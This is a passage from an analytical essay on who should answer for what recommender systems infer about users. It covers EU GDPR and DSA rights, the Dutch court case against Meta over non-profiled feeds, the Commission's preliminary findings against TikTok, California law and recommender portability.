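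This partly avoids the problem that there may be no fact to check. The company would have to show that its method for inferring interests works, but nobody would have to establish whether Ruth likes kettlebells. Meta's surveys suggest that this would be hard to show for some methods. A company could also fail the test even if its inference were accurate. If a service could reliably infer sexuality from television viewing, Wachter and Mittelstadt would still ask whether viewing is an acceptable basis for that inference.

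But the company can justify using a method that is right for 90 per cent of users, and Ruth may be among the other 10 per cent. She would then need the second part of the proposal, the challenge, where she might again have only her word to offer. Many inferences about taste would also fall outside the proposal, which covers only inferences that damage someone's privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. "Interested in kettlebells" is hard to verify, but important decisions don't usually depend on it.

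In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that the United States should give people a right to contest AI decisions. They model this right on due process, the principle that people should get a fair hearing before or after a decision that harms them. Recent American proposals had relied mainly on checking systems in advance. Such checks can show that a system is usually right, but the person affected may know something about their own case that nobody thought to check.

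Legal rights to contest a decision differ in two ways. The law can spell out the procedure in detail or leave it to a general standard, and it can give people only a procedure or also grounds on which they are entitled to win. Article 22 of the GDPR gives a right to contest without saying how the company must handle the dispute or when the person should succeed. American law on credit-card bills is much more specific. If a customer disputes a charge in writing, the card company generally has to acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and resolve it within 90.

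A detailed procedure would get Ruth a prompt reply, but perhaps not a useful one. The company could reply that it had reviewed her complaint and found that she watched sixty kettlebell videos. To make the procedure worthwhile, the law would also have to specify whose view prevails when the user and the company disagree. For ordinary tastes, it could require the company to accept the user's word. Instagram already does roughly this when someone removes an interest from "Your Algorithm". Little harm results if Ruth is wrong about whether she likes kettlebells, so there is little reason to make her prove it.

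Trade secrets are a less serious objection than companies suggest. Ruth can dispute a label without seeing the code behind it, and where the method matters, an authority or court can examine it privately, as in the Austrian case. But that review costs money, which is hard to justify when the dispute is over a video recommendation rather than a loan decision.

The cost of handling disputes depends mostly on how many people complain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform has 100 million users, one in a thousand disputes an inference each year, and each dispute takes half an hour to handle. The platform would need 50,000 hours of work a year, or about 30 full-time staff, which a large platform could easily afford. If one user in ten complained, it would need about 3,000 staff.

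A duty to explain can also change what people write down. The Dutch immigration service in the YS case used to let applicants see its internal analyses. It stopped partly because of the workload and partly because officials had begun to write down fewer of their views. A platform that had to defend every readable label might keep fewer labels and store more of its conclusions as numbers.

### What platforms must disclose

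The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, regulates recommenders more directly. Article 26 requires platforms to let users see, from each advertisement, the main parameters used to decide who sees it and, where applicable, how to change them. This can help users work out what an ad implies. The women in Kant's research, for example, could have learned from a clear notice that the weight-loss ads they saw had to do with their age rather than their weight.

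Article 26 also bans advertisements based on profiling that uses the GDPR's special categories of data. According to the draft guidelines, the ban applies even if the user has consented. The Board's example is a company that infers people's religion from their visits to places of worship or the food they buy, then shows them an ad based on it. The ban covers only ads, so a platform might still use such an inference to recommend videos to Ruth if she explicitly consents.

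Article 27 requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions, including the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. This duty covers how the system works in general, so Ruth could learn that the app takes viewing time into account, but not that it treated twelve seconds of her viewing as a sign of interest in fitness.

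### A feed without a profile

Article 38 goes further for very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender, these platforms must offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling. Such an option might show Ruth the latest posts from accounts she follows. She can choose it without disputing the weight-loss inference or even knowing it exists.

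Switching personalisation off is the simplest remedy the law offers users, but also the least selective, because they can't keep the inferences they like and refuse the ones they don't. All three people in the Chinese interviews who had tried switching it off turned it back on.

If the app kept studying Ruth while she used the non-profiled feed, it would still be making inferences about her, even though she had refused its recommendations. According to the EDPB, a platform should stop collecting and processing data to profile users while that feed is on. It should also present both options equally, avoid nudging users towards the profiled one, and respect their choice.

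Meta argued in its response to the draft that these duties appear in neither the DSA nor the GDPR. Meta is right that Article 38 requires only the option and doesn't mention what the platform may record. In its draft, the Board instead drew on the GDPR's general principle of data minimisation, under which companies should process no more data than they need. The Board's reading seems reasonable, because a company that isn't personalising Ruth's feed can hardly claim to need her viewing history for that purpose. But stopping new profiling doesn't by itself erase the old profile, so the weight-loss label may still be there if she switches back after a month.

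### The Dutch case against Meta

A non-profiled feed is of little use if people can't find it or the app keeps switching it off. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) accused Meta of causing both problems. It said that Facebook and Instagram hid the feed behind a logo, and that people who chose it lost direct access to features such as Direct Messages.

The group sued, and on 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court largely agreed with it. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the court found Meta had breached Article 27. According to CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*, the court also treated automatically returning people to the profiled feed as a prohibited "dark pattern", a design that steers people into choices they might not otherwise make.

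The court gave Meta two weeks to make the option easy to reach and to keep it on until users changed it, even if they closed the app. For each day of delay, Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000, up to €5 million. The case was urgent partly because the Netherlands was holding an election on 29 October. But on 28 October the appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year, so Dutch users voted before Meta had to change anything. Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026, though about 4 per cent of users would have to wait until mid-March.

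In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), decided on 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders and doubled the cap on the penalty to €10 million. The penalty was €100,000 a day, so Meta would have reached the old cap in 50 days, and the judges thought that too weak an incentive for a company of its size. Bits of Freedom had asked for a cap of €100 million.

The group lost on some points. It argued that users of the Instagram app on iPhones wouldn't realise that a small "v" beside "For You" led to the non-profiled feed. The judges thought most people would recognise it as the symbol for a drop-down menu. They didn't rule on the features that disappeared when users switched to that feed, because the group hadn't attached a claim to that complaint. Ruth may therefore get a feed that stays on but is less convenient.

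The appeal judges didn't decide whether Meta had broken the DSA. Meta had withdrawn its arguments on that question and said it would pursue them in full proceedings, since the case so far has concerned only provisional measures. Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) confirms that the company plans a further challenge. The orders apply only to users in the Netherlands.

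Still, the case shows that private groups can enforce the DSA in court without waiting for a regulator. The DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) calls the October ruling the first of its kind. Court action by private groups suits a complaint like this one, because the same menu affected millions of people and a judge could look at it. An inference about one person's taste would be much harder to bring to court. The judges ordered Meta to pay Bits of Freedom €4,697 in costs for the suspension proceedings and the main appeal, which probably covers little of the expense of a case against Meta.

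### If Ruth lived in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act is more explicit about inferences than the GDPR. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone, such as their preferences, characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. The label "interested in weight loss" clearly meets this definition if it is used in such a profile.

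In a formal 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see these inferences even when a business generated them internally. A business doesn't have to disclose an inference that doesn't go into a profile, such as a full postcode that a shop works out to deliver a parcel and then deletes. The attorney general also thought that a business may keep its algorithm secret, but that if it withholds the inferences themselves as trade secrets, it must show that they qualify. Courts tend to respect such opinions but don't have to follow them.

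Californians can also ask a business to correct inaccurate information. Under the state's regulations, the business considers all the circumstances, including whether the information is objective or subjective. If the business got the information from someone else and has no documents to support it, the consumer's word may be enough. That rule would help Ruth against a data broker's label, but an app that inferred the interest itself could cite the sixty videos in its records as support.

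| What Ruth wants | In the EU | In California |
|---|---|---|
| To see the label | Yes, as personal data | Yes, as a listed type of personal information |
| To correct it | If it is inaccurate for its purpose | If it is inaccurate in all the circumstances |
| To delete it | In some cases, such as after a successful objection | Doubtful, because the right covers information collected from her |
| To stop ads based on it | Yes | Only by stopping the sale or sharing of her data, not a platform's use of its own |
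| To get a feed without a profile | Yes, on very large platforms | Not under this law |

California therefore makes it clearer that Ruth can see the inference but gives her fewer ways to stop its use. Its privacy agency finalised rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses must comply from January 2027. The rules let people opt out of some automated decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. They expressly exclude advertising and don't list video feeds among the decisions covered.

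### Changes under negotiation in the EU

Ruth's rights under European law may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as an attempt to cut the cost of complying with the GDPR and other digital laws. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that it would depend on whether the company holding the data could identify the person. That probably wouldn't affect an app that Ruth logs in to, but it could affect ad companies that know her only by a code.

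The member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they would keep the present definition. But Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that their position would also protect trade secrets and weaken data protection in other respects.

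The Commission's proposal would keep the right to contest an automated decision but make such decisions easier to justify, because a company could call one necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A proposed limit on access requests may matter more for Ruth's feed. Companies could refuse a request, or charge for it, if they showed that someone was abusing the right of access for purposes other than protecting their own data.

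People do use access requests for other purposes. Uber drivers have used them to defend their rights as workers, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page about the package on the German site netzpolitik.org. The page also summarises a study in which the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights.

None of this is law yet, and the member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. The privacy group noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counted more than 1,000 amendments proposed there to the GDPR and the related rules on online tracking. If the limit on access survives, Ruth should be safe when she asks for her profile in order to correct it, but a researcher who asked a thousand volunteers to request theirs, to find out how often such profiles are wrong, might not be.

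## Who should answer for what a recommender infers

Most of Ruth's rights under the GDPR have no effect until she uses them. She has to suspect that the app has labelled her, ask to see the label and object to it. If she never does, it is unclear who should answer for the inference by explaining it, correcting it and making up for any harm it causes. Some people would leave this to users, who choose what to click and can adjust their settings. Others would make the platform answerable to each user who objects, or to a regulator for its effects on everyone.

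### Users, who choose what to click

Platforms often defend themselves by pointing to the control users have over their feeds, though they rarely say outright that users are responsible for them. When European regulators accused TikTok in November 2026 of drawing people into harmful streams of videos, the company replied that it gives users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

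The argument for this is reasonable. Ruth usually knows what she wants better than a company or a regulator does, and her behaviour changes her feed. On TikTok, automated accounts that skipped cooking videos saw roughly half as many of them. A platform that had to answer for every inference might also decide which interests are good for her, and she might mind that more than an occasional wrong guess.

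Some users also hold themselves responsible. In *I must have clicked on something*, Einarsson, Petrucci and colleagues (2025) gave 24 readers of the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet new accounts and asked them to read the news on its site for two weeks. Each reader then looked at six lists of articles. Two were based on what similar readers had clicked, two on the content of articles the reader had already read, and two contained the most-read articles. The researchers interviewed each reader individually for about half an hour, then had them compare their recommendations in small groups.

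Most of the readers liked the idea of personalised news. When a recommendation was wrong, they tended to blame themselves instead of the system. The best example came from a faulty list that showed only automatically written articles about house prices. Some readers recognised the error and were annoyed. Others looked for something they had done to cause it, and one wondered whether they had "unconsciously clicked something that triggers these offers". Another remembered that a neighbour had recently sold a house, and noticed that one of the articles was about a property nearby.

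Einarsson and colleagues conclude that readers come to feel partly responsible for what the site shows them. But readers can feel responsible for recommendations they have no power to change. The house-price list, for example, was a fault in the system, and nobody could have fixed it by clicking on different articles.

Even when a click causes a recommendation, the reader may have had no way to foresee it, because the system determines what the click is taken to mean. One young man opened an article about a Norwegian study of gay men in long-term relationships with women because he was interested in why men still feared being labelled gay. The article was in a section on sex and society. For several days afterwards, he said, the site recommended articles about naked women.

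The publisher also influences the clicks it later treats as evidence. Ekstra Bladet's headlines often leave out what the article is about, so readers have to click to find out. One participant admitted that this works. Other signals are ambiguous too. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) points out that people may "like" or share a video because they think its subject deserves attention, or save one to criticise it later.

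The Danish study is small, and its design may have encouraged self-blame. An interviewer sat with each reader and asked them to explain their choices, which probably made them look for causes in their own behaviour. Personalised news was also new to Danish readers. Some readers did suspect the newspaper. One who saw four articles about housing called it "a red flag" and thought the paper was pushing an agenda.

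In *Beyond Possessive Agency*, Mbioh makes a more basic objection to holding users responsible. According to Mbioh, British and European law treats agency as belonging to the user alone, and the platform as a tool that reflects the user's intentions. Mbioh argues that users and recommenders now shape each other so closely that what a user does can't be credited to either one alone. This seems true of Ruth's half minute with the kettlebell video. She watched it, but the app showed it to her because it predicted that she would.

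Mbioh goes too far, though, in claiming that the gap between what these systems predict and what users do has become negligible. The argument relies partly on the law of large numbers, which is about averages. A company may know that 30 per cent of a million users will finish a video but not whether a particular user will. Accurate prediction also doesn't prove influence. A barista may correctly predict a regular customer's order without having influenced it.

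Users have some power over what they see next but very little over how the system interprets what they do. It seems fair to hold a user partly responsible for results she could have foreseen and avoided, such as getting more betting tips after searching for them every night. It is much less fair to hold her responsible when she stops at a video for twelve seconds and the app infers that she wants to lose weight.

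### Platforms, answerable to each user who objects

As Kaminski and Urban argue, the person affected may know something that nobody thought to check. This is especially true of tastes. Only Ruth can tell the platform that she watched the kettlebell videos because a friend makes them. On this view, the platform should have to listen when she says its conclusion is wrong, because it drew that conclusion and benefits from using it.

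Few people will ever complain about a wrong inference. They first have to find out about it, and about three-quarters of the Facebook users in Pew Research Center's survey hadn't known that Facebook kept a list of their interests. Then they have to realise that the inference is wrong, care enough to object, and find out how. A reader who assumes that a newspaper's inference came from something she clicked on sees no reason to complain. Neither does someone who has come to believe the inference, or whose tastes have changed to fit it.

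A low complaint rate is therefore poor evidence that a platform's inferences are accurate. The table compares two invented apps with 100,000 users each.

| | App that hides its inferences | App that displays them |
|---|---|---|
| Users with a wrong inference | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Those who find out about it | 400 (2%) | 1,600 (80%) |
| Those who also realise it is wrong (half) | 200 | 800 |
| Those who complain (one in ten) | 20 | 80 |

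The first app makes wrong inferences about ten times as many people as the second but gets a quarter of the complaints. A regulator that judged the apps by complaints would target the wrong one and give both companies a reason to hide what they infer.

It would be better to ask people who haven't complained. The company, or preferably someone independent, could show randomly chosen users some inferences about them mixed with inferences about other people. This would still miss people whose tastes had changed to fit a mistaken inference.

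Answering complaints one at a time also leaves the cause of a mistake in place. Suppose an app treats watching strength training as a sign of wanting to lose weight, and wrongly labels 50,000 women. If 100 of them complain and the company removes their labels within a month, it has satisfied everyone who objected, but the other 49,900 still have the label.

A carmaker that learns of a brake failure from one driver is expected to check other cars of the same model. A platform could have a similar duty to check whether a complaint points to a fault that affects other users. Ruth's objection would then help people who don't know they have been labelled. But someone would have to make sure the platform did check, and Ruth can't do that herself.

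### Platforms, answerable to regulators

A regulator can investigate without waiting for a complaint. Under Article 34 of the DSA, very large platforms must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design or use of their services. They must do this at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content, damage to elections or fundamental rights, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. In each assessment, platforms must consider how their recommenders contribute to these risks.

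Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks they identify, such as testing and changing their recommenders. Independent auditors check each year whether platforms have met these duties. Platforms must also publish their risk assessments, though they can leave out confidential information.

In *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president for technology, says that the DSA "makes platforms responsible for the effects they can have on their users". The DSA's duties also fit badly with Mbioh's claim that European law treats platforms as neutral tools, because a company doesn't have to assess how a neutral tool affects people.

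One advantage of this approach is that it doesn't depend on whether an inference is true. Someone with an eating disorder may be intensely interested in weight-loss videos. An app that recommends them all day has inferred the interest correctly and may be making the person ill. It also doesn't matter whether the person was interested before they joined the app, which would be very hard to establish afterwards.

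### The finding against TikTok

The European Commission enforces these duties, and on 6 November 2026 it applied them to a recommender. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it says that the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more videos of that type the feed recommends. It calls the result a "rabbit hole" and considers it harmful when the videos concern subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image.

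When someone repeatedly watches or "likes" videos that may be triggering, TikTok's system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest" and recommends more, according to the full press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). The app may have made the same mistake about Ruth and kettlebells, but the consequences here are more serious, since people may keep watching upsetting videos because they are upset.

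According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), the investigators deliberately looked at videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They obtained internal documents and data from TikTok, and psychologists, psychiatrists and system designers helped them study some 20,000 videos. One trend they cited was "what I eat in a day". One such video may be harmless, but officials said that hundreds or thousands of similar ones damage people's well-being.

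The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok neither assessed this risk properly nor reduced it effectively. It thinks that TikTok's efforts to vary the feed don't reduce repetition enough, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that "Not interested" stops working after a while. It blames the last problem on TikTok giving more weight to viewing time than to users' requests to see less of something.

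This seems to conflict with the audit by Kaplan and colleagues, in which pressing "Not interested" got rid of most cooking videos. But their accounts rejected every cooking video they saw, and the topic sometimes came back once the accounts started watching it again. Someone drawn to videos that upset them will probably press the button on some and watch others to the end.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want and to stop using viewing time to make recommendations. It also wants controls that are easier to find and use, and regular tests of the algorithm. Dropping viewing time would change how TikTok makes inferences about every user, which Ruth could not do by complaining about her own feed.

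Relying on stated preferences wouldn't necessarily protect the people the Commission is most worried about. Someone with an eating disorder may deliberately ask for weight-loss videos. The change could also make the feed worse for people who are happy with it and never press any buttons. Stated preferences can correct wrong inferences, but harmful repetition can also come from accurate ones, and preventing it may require a limit on how many similar videos appear in a row.

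TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort how its platform works and its commitment to safety. The findings are not a final decision. TikTok can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. If the Commission still thinks TikTok broke the law, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, doesn't publish its revenue, but according to Stokel-Walker it reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in 2025. Six per cent of that is about $11 billion.

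The new findings follow others from February, when the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. It said these features can put users into "autopilot mode". The Commission asked for changes such as phasing out endless scrolling and adding effective breaks, including at night. Stokel-Walker reports that TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

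### Objections to relying on regulators

The most obvious objection is that enforcement is slow. The Commission opened its case against TikTok on 19 February 2024, and in November 2026 it still hadn't made a final decision on addictive design. A child who was 13 when the case began is now 15 or 16. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a German digital rights group, argues that the Commission needn't wait, because the DSA allows temporary measures where users are at risk of serious harm. Bot Mutiny notes, however, that the part of the case about advertising transparency ended in December 2025 with binding commitments from TikTok.

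Another objection is that the harms are vague. The DSA doesn't specify how many videos about dieting are too many, so a company can't be sure when it has done enough. But companies can also take advantage of this vagueness. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined the risk assessment TikTok published in 2025. TikTok accepts that repeated viewing of similar videos may harm people's well-being even when each video follows its rules. Yet it gives a single rating to all "Online Engagement Risks", a category that also includes spending too long on the app and comparing oneself with others. It rates the category as medium-high risk before its safeguards and medium after them.

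The lower rating is based partly on how many videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that this count can't show whether people still get one permitted video after another on the same theme. The assessment also judges TikTok's user controls by how many people use them, not by whether they work.

Isola argues that the test of safeguards should be whether they reduce how often, and for how long, people get recommendations that are harmful because they are repeated. An average could still mislead. Suppose weight-loss videos make up 1 per cent of the feed for 990 users and 60 per cent for the other ten, an average of 1.59 per cent. A safeguard halves the share for the 990 but does nothing for the ten. The average falls to about 1.1 per cent, and the company can truthfully report a reduction of nearly a third, although the ten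 people most at risk see as many of these videos as before.

The most convincing evidence would come from giving a safeguard to some users at random and comparing them with others. TikTok seems to have been able to make such a comparison. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which found that the company had kept about 10 per cent of its users as a control group that didn't receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of them was a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022. The case shows why a company can't treat such a comparison as an ordinary product test, although it doesn't show that the missing safeguards caused his death.

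A fixed rule would avoid some of these problems, because a regulator could enforce it without measuring harm. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would stop platforms from relying only on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. But such a rule may also restrict harmless recommendations.

Finally, this kind of enforcement does very little for any one person. If TikTok pays a fine, none of it goes to users. Ruth could complain to her national regulator, and the DSA lets people seek compensation for losses caused by a breach, but she would have to prove that the breach harmed her personally. A wrong guess that she likes kettlebells is also far too minor to count as a systemic risk. The regulator might improve the feed for millions of people without anyone telling Ruth what the app has inferred about her.

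### Competition between recommenders

If Ruth dislikes what a recommender infers about her, she might prefer to use a different one. At present, she would usually have to leave the whole platform to do that, including her friends and the trainers she follows there.

In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) explain why this puts platforms in such a strong position. A platform has "information power" because it selects and orders what users see, and "intermediation power" because it stands between groups who need each other, especially when businesses depend on it to reach customers. Recommendation power combines the two. A kettlebell trainer who can reach Ruth only through the app depends on its ranking for an audience, and the same ranking determines which trainers Ruth finds.

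Franck and Peitz compare a platform's recommendations with independent advice, and list fifteen other objectives that might make the two differ. These include selling the platform's own products, creating space for advertisements and keeping users engaged. Another is learning about users' preferences, so an app might show Ruth a chess video partly to see how she reacts. She can't easily tell whether an item is prominent because it suits her, because somebody paid for it, or because the platform owns it.

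Recommenders are hard to police after the fact because competition authorities are used to judging particular acts, such as cutting off a rival, while a platform adjusts its ranking all the time. The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules in advance for the largest "gatekeeper" platforms, but Franck and Peitz note that it doesn't regulate recommendation power as such. It bars a gatekeeper from ranking its own products more favourably than its rivals' products. That protects a company selling kettlebells on a large marketplace, but it doesn't stop the marketplace from inferring that a customer wants one.

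Some researchers would go further and separate recommenders from platforms, so that Ruth could stay on the app and choose who ranks her feed. The platform would then have to decide what happens to her profile when she switches. Buhayh, Canel and colleagues (2026) simulated four possible rules for this in *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem*.

| Rule | Does the profile move with the user? | Does the old recommender keep it? |
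|---|---|---|
| Algorithm-specific | No | Yes |
| Cold start | No | No |
| User ownership | Yes | No |
| Universal profile | Yes | Yes |

The simulation used data on films, books and video games. One recommender covered every genre and another specialised in a niche, which for films was romance. Everyone started with the general recommender and could consider switching once their satisfaction fell below 0.2. The model updated satisfaction after each round:

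new satisfaction = (2 × old satisfaction + score for the latest recommendations)/3

If Ruth's satisfaction is 0.26 and her next recommendations score only 0.05, her satisfaction falls to 0.19 and she considers leaving. If she had started at 0.4, one bad round would not have been enough to make her consider it.

In earlier simulations by some of the same researchers, a choice of recommenders helped people with unusual tastes and the creators who cater to them. In the new study, the effect of the portability rules on users varied with the recommendation algorithm, so it is difficult to argue from this evidence for one rule everywhere.

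The model scores recommendations against a set of genre preferences that it assigns to each user, so it is of little use for understanding people whose tastes change to fit their feed. These people may be satisfied and never think of switching. Competition would then fail to help them, just as a complaints system does.

Moving a profile to a new recommender can also carry over a mistake. If Ruth takes her viewing history with her, the new recommender will have the same sixty kettlebell videos to work from and may well make the same inference. If she leaves it behind, she loses the inferences that were right along with the wrong one. European data protection authorities interpret the GDPR's right to data portability as covering records of what people did but not what a company inferred from them, so the right doesn't solve this problem. Ideally, Ruth could take her corrections too, so that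 she wouldn't have to tell every new recommender that she isn't trying to lose weight.

Choice could also make it less clear who is responsible. If the app supplied Ruth's history and another company ranked her feed, each could blame the other for a wrong inference. The simplest solution would be to hold the company that drew the inference responsible for it, and the app responsible for the accuracy of the history.

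### What platforms would have to record, disclose and prove

Each approach requires something of platforms, even the one that makes users responsible. Ruth can't fairly be blamed for her feed if its buttons don't do what she has reason to expect.

| Approach | Record | Disclose | Prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users are responsible | Each user's settings and requests | Which actions count as signals, and what each control changes | That the controls work as described |
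| The platform answers to each user | Readable inferences, the evidence for them and any disputes | The inference and the reasons for it, to the person concerned | That it had good grounds, or has stopped using the inference |
| The platform answers to regulators | How often users get long runs of similar items, and the results of tests | Risk assessments and audits to the public, and detailed data to regulators | That its safeguards work, including for the users most exposed |
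| Users can choose a recommender | Activity and corrections in a format that other companies can use | What each recommender aims for and what data it receives | That it gives rival recommenders the same access as its own |

Some of these duties conflict with privacy. To explain in June why Ruth got a particular video in January, the app would need to keep a record of what it had predicted about her at the time. If she sees 300 videos a day, the app would keep about 110,000 records a year. The GDPR bars companies from keeping more personal data than they need. A sensible compromise might be for the company to keep the evidence for readable labels for as long as it uses those labels, but the reasons for individual recommendations for only a few weeks.

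Regulators could work mostly with figures for large groups, which needn't identify anyone. But to show that a safeguard protects people with eating disorders, a platform would have to know which users have one, and it shouldn't try to infer that. It could instead ask volunteers to share both their health information and their feeds, or let outside researchers test the system with simulated accounts.
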